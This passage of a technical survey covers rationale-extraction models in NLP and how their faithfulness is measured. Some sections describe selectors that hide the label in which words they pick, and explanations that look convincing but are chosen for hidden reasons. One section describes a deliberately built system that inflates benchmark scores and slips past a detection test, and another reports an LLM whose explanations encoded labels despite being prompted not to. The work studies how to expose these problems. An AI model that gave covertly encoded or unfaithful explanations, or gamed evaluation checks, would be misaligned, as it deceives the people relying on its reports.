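None of the rationales for the short reviews was fully comprehensive. The discarded words still allowed about 73% of the labels to be predicted correctly, compared with 51.3% for a network that received no words. On the Ask Ubuntu questions, the 2016 model's discarded words produced better rankings than its selected words, with a mean average precision of 47.8 versus 43.6. With the third player, the selected words did better, but only slightly, scoring 48.6 versus 46.1 for the discarded words.

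People also found the words discarded by the introspective model with the third player less informative than those discarded by the 2016 model. Two evaluators read reviews with the rationale blanked out and guessed the label. They were right 58.0% of the time for the introspective model and 63.5% of the time for the 2016 model. They said the remaining text was not enough to judge by 54.0% of the time for the introspective model and 43.5% of the time for the 2016 model.

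### Searching trained models for codes

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a way its reader would not expect. Besides position, they mention punctuation, such as selecting commas for one label and full stops for another. A selector can also signal a label by leaving out the evidence for every other label.

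To check whether models trained in the usual way do this, they trained another network to guess a model's prediction from its mask alone, without the words. For the 2016 model, the guesses were right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on news articles with four possible topics, where chance is 25%. On a three-label dataset called Evidence Inference, the guesses were no better than chance.

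Jacovi and Goldberg also tried to guess the predictions from the length of the selected text and how many capital letters and certain punctuation marks it contained. On film reviews, they were right 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when they used the same counts for the full text.

They stress that these tests do not prove that the predictor used such signals. A mask also reveals the length of the text and where the evidence is, and both may differ between labels even if the selector is not encoding the label. In the model of Jain and colleagues, the selector gets no feedback from the predictor, so the two cannot learn a shared code. But its masks also predicted the label better than chance on all six datasets tested, so at least some of the information in a mask comes from another source.

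Zheng and colleagues also used ordinarily trained models in their word-replacement experiments. The unstable selections described earlier occurred across most sentences, and HardKuma was especially unstable in selecting words such as determiners and prepositions. These words could serve as subtle cues, but the experiments measured only how the selections changed, so they do not show that the predictor used a code.

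Jethani and colleagues developed a more direct test, EVAL-X, a network that learns to predict the label from random selections of the input. A coin toss decides whether to keep each part, so during training the choice of parts contains no information about the label. When EVAL-X later receives a selector's choices, it has to rely on what the selected parts contain. Training a new network on the selector's choices and measuring its accuracy is a less reliable check, because that network could learn the code too.

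Jethani and colleagues applied the test to images, using models with the same basic design as select-then-predict models for text. One of them, L2X, learned to recognise handwritten digits from a single selected pixel. It identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, but EVAL-X identified only 11.4% from the same pixels, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. The selector had evidently recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position for the predictor. Nobody had trained L2X to use a code, but it could not have been accurate with only one pixel otherwise. The researchers chose the one-pixel limit because they wanted each model to keep as few pixels as possible while staying within five percentage points of the accuracy of a network that used the full image.

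Selections also seem to have revealed the label under less extreme limits on selection. On chest X-rays labelled as showing either a normal or an enlarged heart, three jointly trained models were at least 73% accurate, but EVAL-X was only 52% to 54% accurate when given their selections.

A low EVAL-X score doesn't always mean that the selections encode the label. Coin tosses keep about half of each image, so EVAL-X is trained on almost no images that are nearly empty. This could explain part of another digit model's drop from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X performed similarly to networks trained separately for each possible selection, but they checked this on artificial data with only 11 inputs. The conclusion is safe for the single pixel, because one pixel could not identify a digit.

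They also built a model, REAL-X, whose predictor learns only from random selections, so it cannot learn the selector's code. REAL-X identified 93.8% of the digits, and EVAL-X identified 86.7% from REAL-X's selections. For 50 of the X-rays, two radiologists ranked four models' selections by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the other three models averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

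### Convincing words chosen for hidden reasons

A reader would notice something wrong with "Pours", but the selected words can also look like good evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review by someone who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose the selector has learned from human highlights, and "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews in its training data than "disappointed" is. The selector might decide on "negative" because of "Iran" but select "disappointed", because people would avoid giving the country as a reason. If the film had been about Hawaii, the model would have predicted "positive".

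Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. They argue that accurately reporting which words the predictor received is not enough, because people also make assumptions about why those words were chosen. People may assume that a highlight is a summary made before the decision, or evidence gathered to support a decision already made, but select-then-predict training does not guarantee that it is either.

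More convincing highlights would not solve this problem. In the example, highlighting "disappointed" makes the prediction look like an innocent mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider it unethical to train models to produce plausible highlights, because this can make a mistake deceptive.

One proposal reverses the order of selection and prediction. The predictor first labels the full text, the selector then chooses words that support this label, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the label, but this guarantees only that the chosen words support the prediction, not that they caused it or include all the evidence.

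Jacovi and Goldberg used this approach to investigate why BERT had classified a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology instead of business. BERT classified the story correctly without the headline, but adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought the mistake back.

Zheng and colleagues agree that the problem lies in the selector, but they want it to choose words before the prediction and in a way that people can understand. They also object that a model may behave arbitrarily when words are missing from its input. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly addressed this by including randomly highlighted texts in BERT's training.

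### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition that covers both meaningless selections and convincing ones. A selector is encoding if, for some selections that it actually makes,

$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a)$$

The right side is the probability of the label $y$ given that the words at positions $v$ are $a$. The left side also conditions on $E_v = 1$, which means that the selector chose exactly those positions. If the two probabilities differ, the choice of positions contains information about the label beyond what the words provide. For example, suppose half of all reviews that begin with "Pours" are negative. Given only the first word, the probability that the review is negative is 50%, but knowing that the selector in the opening example kept only this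 word raises it to 100%.

The definition also applies when the selected word sounds relevant. Suppose a reviewer writes that their day was terrible and the movie was not great. A selector could use "not great" to classify the review as negative but select "terrible", because it is more often a sign of a negative review. "Terrible" supports the right label, but here it describes the reviewer's day, not the movie.

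A selector that is not encoding may still be useless. For example, a selector that always keeps the first word cannot be encoding, because its choice never varies, but the first word is rarely good evidence. The definition guarantees only that the selected words contain all the information about the label that the rationale provides.

Puli and colleagues use a small example to show that removing all the evidence from the discarded part does not prevent encoding. The example has three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is heads, the label matches $a$ with 90% probability. If $c$ is tails, it matches $b$ with the same probability. The selector keeps $a$ when $c$ is heads and $b$ when $c$ is tails, but never keeps $c$ itself.

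If we know only that $a$ is heads, the probability that the label is heads is 70%, because $a$ matters only half the time. If we also know that the selector chose $a$, the probability rises to 90%, so the selector is encoding. But the two discarded coins reveal nothing about the label, so tests that score a rationale by how well the label can be predicted from the remaining input would give this one a perfect score. It also meets the conditions of Yu and colleagues' theorem, as long as the margin $h$ is at most about 0.37. The third player can therefore prevent a selector from discarding the evidence, but not from hiding why that evidence matters.

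Jethani and colleagues had described the same problem with a medical example. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. A rationale that shows only the scan hides the role of the blood test. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best jointly trained models leave out inputs that, like the blood test, determine which other input to use. In their experiments with artificial data, three jointly trained models left out this input in 38% to 76% of cases, while REAL-X always included it.

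EVAL-X can also favour encoding when rationales must be short. According to Puli and colleagues, only a selector that is not encoding can achieve the best possible EVAL-X score, but a length limit may make that score unattainable. If the selector may keep only one coin, the encoding selector's average log-probability under EVAL-X is −0.44, where higher is better. A selector that always keeps $c$ isn't encoding, but it scores only −0.69, because $c$ alone reveals nothing about the label.

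Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, builds on a measure of how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond the selected values. This measure is zero only when there is no encoding, and in the coin example it is about 0.15 bits. They proved that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding selector above every encoding one. They then applied it to a large language model's explanations of sentiment in film reviews and found encoding, even though their prompts had asked the model to avoid it.

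## 2020 to 2023: Measuring extracted rationales

By 2019, researchers were testing extractive rationales on beer reviews, film reviews, medical articles and encyclopaedia passages, but they used different measures for each, which made methods hard to compare. DeYoung and colleagues therefore put seven existing datasets into a common format for ERASER and proposed two kinds of score. Agreement scores estimate plausibility by comparing a model's rationale with the words that people marked. Removal scores are an attempt to measure faithfulness by how much the model's confidence changes when words are removed.

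### The seven datasets

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words | Share of words marked | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Judge whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome in a clinical trial | 4,761 | 1.3% | – |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | Judge whether the review is positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
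| FEVER | Judge whether a Wikipedia extract supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Choose among five answers to a commonsense question | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Judge how a hypothesis relates to a premise | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The figures suggest good agreement, though some come from small samples (24 documents for FEVER). For the film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote. Each annotator's own choices count towards that vote, so these figures probably overstate how well two people agree.

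Another difficulty is that some of the original annotators had marked only enough evidence to justify the label. A model that selects a real complaint in a film review can lose points because the original annotator didn't mark it. DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in some of the film reviews, BoolQ articles and clinical reports. The clinical reports needed medical professionals, who took about half an hour for each. In the film reviews set aside for validation, the original marks covered 7.5% of the words, while the exhaustive marks on 50 reviews covered 19.1%.

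### Scoring agreement with people

Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because one extra word rarely changes what a rationale means. ERASER has two more lenient scores for models that select words outright. Suppose a person marks eight words in the invented beer review, "cloudy" and "flat in the glass, without any foam", and a model selects only "without any foam".

The first score, token F1, counts single words. All three words the model selected are among the marked ones, so precision is 100%. The model selected three of the eight marked words, so recall is 37.5%. F1 combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.55.

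The other score counts whole passages. A selected passage matches a marked one if the number of words they share, divided by the number of words in the two combined (counting shared words once), is greater than 0.5. Here the passages share three words out of seven, or 0.43, so they don't match and passage F1 is zero. If the model had selected "cloudy", "flat" and "foam" instead, token F1 would still be 0.55, but passage F1 would rise to 0.40 because "cloudy" would match exactly. Most readers would probably still learn more from "without any foam".

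Many methods give each word an importance score instead of selecting words. For these, ERASER ranks the words by score and calculates precision and recall for the top word, the top two and so on. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. On CoS-E, a random ranking had an area of 0.594, higher than the areas for two of the three other methods that DeYoung and colleagues tried.

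They also tested the 2016 selection model, trained with and without human highlights, and a pipeline of two separately trained BERT networks, one to select text and one to predict the label. Each table cell gives the label F1 score, then the token F1 score for the rationales.

| Dataset | 2016 model, labels only | 2016 model with highlights | BERT pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.920 / 0.322 | 0.914 / 0.285 | 0.860 / 0.145 |
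| FEVER | 0.718 / 0.000 | 0.719 / 0.234 | 0.877 / 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 / 0.000 | 0.655 / 0.456 | 0.633 / 0.412 |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 / 0.379 | 0.917 / 0.692 | 0.733 / 0.701 |

On MultiRC, the 2016 model trained without human highlights selected none of the words that people had marked, yet its labels were almost as good as when it was trained with them. Agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. The table is less useful for ranking the designs because the comparisons were uneven. On FEVER, the 2016 model had to use older word vectors because a BERT version required too much computation. On the film reviews, the pipeline could select only whole sentences, while the annotators had marked phrases.

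DeYoung and colleagues did not calculate removal scores for these models because they considered them faithful by construction. Degeneration shows that this assumption does not always hold.

### Deleting the rationale, or everything else

The removal scores need no human marks. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text, $p(x\setminus r)$ for the probability after deletion of the rationale, and $p(r)$ for the probability on the rationale alone. Then

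$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full beer review, 0.35 with the rationale removed and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the probability drops sharply without it, and low sufficiency, because the probability drops little when the model is given only the rationale. Deleting the rationale also produced the contrast documents in 2007, but here the deletion tests a finished model.

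The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score is better, and later papers reverse the scale in different ways. The same rationale would score 0.95 in one of the papers discussed below and −0.05 in another, with higher values better in both. In ERASER's version, either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its prediction when the text that supposedly supported it was removed.

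When a method gives each word an importance score, someone has to decide how many words count as the rationale. One option is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. ERASER also has an averaged version, which repeats the deletion for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal B|}\big(p(x)-p(x\setminus r_k)\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal B|$ is the number of cut-offs, which is five, and $r_k$ contains the words up to cut-off $k$. At $k=0$ no words are deleted, so that term is zero. If the five deletions lower the probability by 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, averaged comprehensiveness is 1.70 divided by 6, or 0.28. Sufficiency is averaged the same way, but with the top words kept instead of deleted.

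DeYoung and colleagues used the averaged scores to compare three ways of ranking words for the same classifier. The first uses the classifier's attention weights. The second uses gradients, which indicate how much a tiny change to a word's vector would affect the output. The third, LIME, runs the classifier on many copies of a text with some words removed, then fits a simple formula that estimates each word's effect.

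| Ranking | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On the film reviews, attention best matched the words people had marked, but LIME had the best removal scores, so a ranking can be more plausible yet apparently less faithful. On FEVER, attention's removal scores were about the same as a random ranking's. LIME's good removal scores are less surprising given that LIME itself finds important words by removing words.

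### Why human judgement cannot settle faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in the same year that researchers should never use human judgement to evaluate faithfulness. People can't tell whether a rationale is accurate unless they already understand how the model reached its prediction, in which case they don't need the rationale. Human highlights are no better, because a faithful rationale may consist of words that no annotator would mark, like "Posting" and "Host" in the earlier example. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to test "inherently interpretable" models in the same way as any others, whereas ERASER exempted them.

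They found that existing tests of faithfulness depend on three assumptions, often unstated:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Very different rationales for two nearly identical reviews would count against a method.
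- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

Removal scores depend on the third assumption, which language often violates. Deleting "not" from "the movie was not great" turns the sentence into praise, rather than leaving a text with less evidence for "negative". Comprehensiveness would be high, but partly because the remaining words now mean something different. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it.

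Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Critics had been refuting one method after another with counterexamples, and they expected this to continue indefinitely, because any rationale simplifies what the model did and must therefore be wrong about some inputs. They suggested measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs. People could then use a method only where it is reliable, which might include film reviews but not question answering. This is sensible, but it requires a score that rises with faithfulness. ERASER's removal scores at least vary by degree, and three groups of researchers tested what they measure.

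### Texts unlike any in the training data

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that if removing words changes a single trained model's prediction, the removal undoubtedly caused the change. For such a model, they were not convinced by the usual objection that confidence may drop because the remaining text is strange, rather than because evidence was lost. A beer review reduced to "cloudy flat foam", for example, is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

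Their own objection is that people expect a rationale to reflect what the model learned from its data, but training does not determine how a model responds to a kind of text absent from its training data. The response to such text depends heavily on accidents such as the network's random starting values.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's standard placeholder for a hidden word. Every altered input is then just that placeholder, which never appeared in the sentiment training. Suppose the model gives "enchanting" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it happens to give the placeholder 0.90, the word's importance is 0.05. A model trained from a different random start might give the placeholder 0.20, which would make the importance 0.75, even though both models had learned the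 same thing about "enchanting".

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, as ERASER does; replacing them with the placeholder; replacing their vectors with zeros; blocking the network's attention to them; and averaging over likely substitutes from a language model. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from film-review sentences and inference pairs. They took a smaller drop in accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were less strange. The placeholder and blocked attention worked best. Using zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the placeholder, and averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

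As a remedy, they also proposed training the model on incomplete texts. Each training text gets a second copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on full texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

The removal scores changed a lot. The table gives two examples, with scores multiplied by 100, for LIME and for two methods that search for rationales with good scores. Random search tries many random selections, typically about 1,000, and keeps the best. Local search starts with ten random selections and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping those that improve the score.

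| Method | Inference, sufficiency: ordinary model | Inference, sufficiency: after the remedy | BoolQ, comprehensiveness: ordinary model | BoolQ, comprehensiveness: after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 72.78 | 47.80 |

Most of these scores became much worse after the remedy. According to Hase and colleagues, this is because it is easier to find words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the model has never learned how to treat incomplete texts. They warn against preferring ordinary models on the grounds that their predictions seem easier to explain. They admit that the remedy may not remove all influence of the random start. It also has to be applied during training, so it cannot help explain a model already in use.

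Random search was better than LIME on sufficiency in nine out of ten comparisons, even though it doesn't estimate which words matter. Hase and colleagues recommend local search, which did better still. But these methods select whatever words score well, so the strength of the recommendation depends on how well the score measures the quality of a rationale.

### Human rationales under the same scores

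If human rationales are a gold standard, as we assume when we use agreement scores, they should also do well on removal scores. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* on six datasets with four kinds of model, from logistic regression (a weighted sum of words) to RoBERTa (a stronger relative of BERT). They reversed the sufficiency score so that 1 is best.

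The human rationales often scored badly, for several reasons. In one FEVER example, the annotator left out the title of the album that the claim was about, and sufficiency was 0.005. In a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, an annotator marked one insult and missed another, so sufficiency was 1.0 but comprehensiveness was only 0.001. Sometimes the model caused the low score. One premise described a man who "sits" on a couch, the hypothesis had him "laying down", and the annotator marked only those words. Sufficiency was 0.002, apparently because the model had not learned that they conflict.

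RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but in five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or another simple model. The same rationale can therefore score worse with a better model, and Carton and colleagues warn against comparing these scores across models. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had settled.

Part of the problem is that models have a default answer. The attack classifier predicted "no attack" even for an empty comment. For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one.", the annotator had marked nothing, and this empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971. Carton and colleagues therefore adjusted both scores by the model's output on an empty text, $p(\varnothing)$. Leaving aside some limits that keep the results between 0 and 1, the adjusted scores are

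$$\frac{p(r)-p(\varnothing)}{p(x)-p(\varnothing)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p(x)-p(x\setminus r)}{p(x)-p(\varnothing)}$$

In the earlier example, the probability was 0.90 with the full text and 0.85 with the rationale alone. If the empty text gives 0.20, the full text adds 0.70 and the rationale adds 0.65, so adjusted sufficiency is 0.93. If the empty text gives 0.80, the full text adds only 0.10 and the rationale 0.05, so adjusted sufficiency is 0.50. The unadjusted score is the same in both cases. With this correction, rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than no text.

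A model's confidence can also drop without its accuracy falling. On MultiRC, human rationales had an unadjusted sufficiency of 0.85, yet RoBERTa classified more examples correctly from the rationales than from the full passages. On the short film-review sentences, sufficiency was almost the same but accuracy fell. Carton and colleagues suggest also training a new model on the rationales alone, to find out how useful they could be to a model adapted to such short texts. In four of the six datasets, the new model classified rationales more accurately than the model trained on full texts did.

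Finally, they moved random words from the human rationales back into the remaining text, a few at a time. In reviews and comments, the rationales stayed sufficient even after many words had been moved, but comprehensiveness fell quickly. This suggests that the marked words were redundant and that many of them could indicate the label alone. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly, which suggests that the words work only in combination, like "mother" and "daughter" in the earlier example. A list of repeated complaints and a single argument with several parts can therefore get the same score.

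### Better scores without better rationales

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how easily someone could raise the scores on purpose. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people try to maximise it.

They put a second network, a detector, in front of an ordinary classifier. The detector learns to tell whether a text is complete, only a rationale, or what remains after a rationale is deleted. Complete texts go to the classifier as usual. For a rationale alone, the system outputs a probability of 1 for the label the rationale supports. For the remaining text, it outputs 0 for that label. As long as the detector recognises complete texts, their predictions and rationales stay the same.

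On the film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention. On BoolQ, it rose from 0.03 to 0.73 for a gradient method. Random highlights on the film reviews went from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 without the trick. Sufficiency on the film reviews rose by only 0.05 on average, because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on the rationales alone, which left little room for improvement. The F1 score for labels was unchanged on the film reviews and BoolQ but sometimes fell by about a point on FEVER and MultiRC, presumably because the detector misclassified some complete texts as fragments.

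Such a system would have to be built deliberately, but it shows that the scores can change enormously while everything a user sees stays the same. Training on incomplete texts, as Hase and colleagues propose, does not solve this, because a developer who wanted a high ranking could skip that training. Hsia and colleagues add that a retrained model is no longer the model people wanted to explain.

They also built a selector that encodes the label but passes the test of EVAL-X, the network trained on random selections to expose such selectors. It takes the classifier's prediction and selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words per film review, EVAL-X got 83.7% of the labels right, compared with the classifier's 92.5%. The selector narrowly passed, because they allowed a drop of up to ten points before they classed a method as encoding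 the label. With 100 words, EVAL-X reached 92.4%. With five or fewer, the selector would have failed the test.

Words typical of negative reviews are often real evidence that a review is negative, so EVAL-X was not exactly wrong to accept them. But the method chose them without any information about how the classifier had reached its prediction. A good EVAL-X score therefore indicates that the words support the label, but it does not show that the classifier relied on them.

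Researchers continue to use removal scores despite these objections. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the averaged versions to measure how removing parts of large language models affects the faithfulness of explanations. Others have adopted a softer form of removal, which Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes it as erasing a random part of each word's vector, depending on the word's importance. A word with an importance of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its vector in the sufficiency test and about 20% in the comprehensiveness test. According to *Noiser* (2025), this corrects a flaw in ordinary removal, which treats all the selected words as equally important. A partly erased vector may disturb a model less than a missing word, but it still does not normally occur in training.

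The two scores can also disagree. Suppose again that a model is 0.90 confident on the full text. Rationale A alone gives a confidence of 0.88, and removing it leaves 0.80. Rationale B alone gives 0.60, and removing it leaves 0.30. A is better on sufficiency (0.02 against 0.30), while B is better on comprehensiveness (0.60 against 0.10). Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals occur and argue that faithfulness alone does not determine which score is right. The purpose of the rationale has to justify the choice. American lenders, for instance, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the rules and purpose of that notice support some ways of testing the reasons but leave other choices open.

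### Whether highlights help people catch mistakes

One practical purpose of explanations is to help people notice when a model is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a flaw in earlier studies that had found people make better decisions when a system explains its advice. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the system's help. The system alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

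Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online and chose questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Participants judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either highlights from LIME or a phrase that one of the researchers had picked. For the logic questions, the researchers prepared short written arguments. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy above 90% on the reviews. The system was right 84% of the time, so they couldn't earn the bonus by always following it.

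On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they also saw the system's recommendation and confidence, which was better than either people or the system alone. Adding highlights brought accuracy to 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved on showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, such highlights also helped people when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the system's mistakes there were obvious to people, who then learned to trust it less.

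The researcher chose convincing phrases for each label without reference to how the classifier worked, so the phrases were plausible by design, but there was no reason to expect them to be faithful. Participants rated them as more useful than LIME's highlights but did not make significantly better decisions with them.

The study does not show whether LIME's highlights were faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg had argued, users' success is not a test of faithfulness, and neither is their failure. The study measured only accuracy, although some participants said highlights helped them read faster. Doctors or other experts might also use explanations differently from online workers.

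Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for both possible answers whenever the system was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to work out the right answer themselves, and they had no extra warning when the system was confident and wrong. Another possible cause is that participants saw the recommendation before forming their own opinion. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing it only after people give a first answer, although this would take more time.

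## 2020 to 2026: Attempts to repair selection models

Jain and colleagues trained a BERT version of the 2016 model five times to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, changing only the random starting point. Its F1 score, averaged over the two labels, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The selector and the predictor learn together from noisy feedback, so some training runs may fail while others succeed. Both this model and HardKuma also tended to select the whole text or nothing. Jain and colleagues had to set a fixed length for the rationales at test time to compare these models fairly with other methods.

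### Training the parts separately

Their own method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), avoids joint training:

1. Train a BERT classifier on the full texts in the ordinary way.
2. Use it to give every word an importance score, taken from its attention weights or its gradients.
3. Keep the words with the highest scores, or the passage of a fixed length with the highest total score.
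4. Train a new BERT classifier on the kept words alone, and give it only such words at test time.

The invented beer review has 23 words, so keeping 20% leaves about five. These might be "cloudy", "flat", "without", "foam" and "lovely", or the passage "the glass, without any foam". No step requires random masks, so ordinary gradient descent works throughout.

The table gives F1 scores for the best version of each method, with all of them based on BERT.

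| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | 2016 model | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts only) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The comparison slightly favored FRESH, because its column shows the best of four versions and the other two methods had only two each. FRESH was also more stable. On the film-review sentences, its scores with attention ranged only from 0.80 to 0.82, though on Evidence Inference they ranged from 0.59 to 0.73.

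As in the 2016 model, the guarantee covers only the predictor's input, here the words passed to the second classifier. It holds even if the attention weights poorly reflect how the first classifier worked. But the first classifier received the full text, and its label may have depended on a word that step 3 removed. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily explain why it selected a particular rationale or how the second classifier used it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that FRESH's masks can also still reveal something about the label.

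People who saw only the passages that FRESH selected from 100 film reviews guessed 92% of the labels correctly, compared with 88% for the 2016 model's passages and 84% for random passages of the same length. Random passages presumably scored that high because 30% of a long review nearly always includes some opinion. On MultiRC, people were right 69% of the time with FRESH's passages, 65% with random ones and 87% with human highlights.

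### When both networks settle on the wrong sentence

Noise is only part of the trouble with joint training. Suppose a model has to predict the rating for smell from one sentence of a review. Sentence A describes the smell and sentence B describes the look. If the selector happens to start by choosing B, the predictor gets practice only with B. When the selector then tries A, the predictor handles it badly, the loss is high, and the selector goes back to B. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this problem interlocking and illustrates it with losses like these:

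| | Predictor trained on A | Predictor trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps B | 20 | 2 |

The lowest loss is 1, when both networks use A. But if both use B, neither can reduce the loss by changing alone.

Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the selector keeps A. The average loss is $\pi + 20(1-\pi)$ with the predictor trained on A and $10\pi + 2(1-\pi)$ with the one trained on B. Even if the model always had the better of these two predictors, the loss would rise from 2 at $\pi = 0$ to about 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$ before falling to 1 at $\pi = 1$. A selector that starts at $\pi = 0$ and moves only in small steps that lower its loss therefore never reaches $\pi = 1$.

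The paper proves that the loss is concave in the selector's probabilities if the predictor is the best possible one for each selector. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in $\pi$. Using the best predictor at each $\pi$ gives a curve that follows the lowest of these lines, and such a curve can be flat or bulge upwards but never sag in the middle. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and some of those choices may be bad.

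The proposed remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor that reads every sentence, weighted by the selector's probability of keeping it. This predictor trains on A to some extent as long as A's probability is above zero. The selector learns from the second predictor's loss, with a penalty when the two predictors disagree. After training, the model predicts from the selected text alone, without the second predictor.

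To provoke interlocking, the researchers first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. They then trained the whole model to predict the rating for smell or palate. Human annotators had found evidence for these ratings in the opening sentence of at most 0.5% of the test reviews. After 20 rounds of the initial training on opening sentences, the 2016 design still selected the opening sentence in 80.5% of the reviews when predicting smell, and A2R did so in 41.5%. Their F1 scores for agreement with the human annotations were 11.0 and 46.3 out of 100, respectively.

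For palate, both models failed after 20 rounds. The 2016 design chose the opening sentence every time but still classified 75.6% of the reviews correctly, so its accuracy gave little sign of the failure. After 10 rounds, A2R recovered to an agreement score of 45.5, while the 2016 design reached 5.5.

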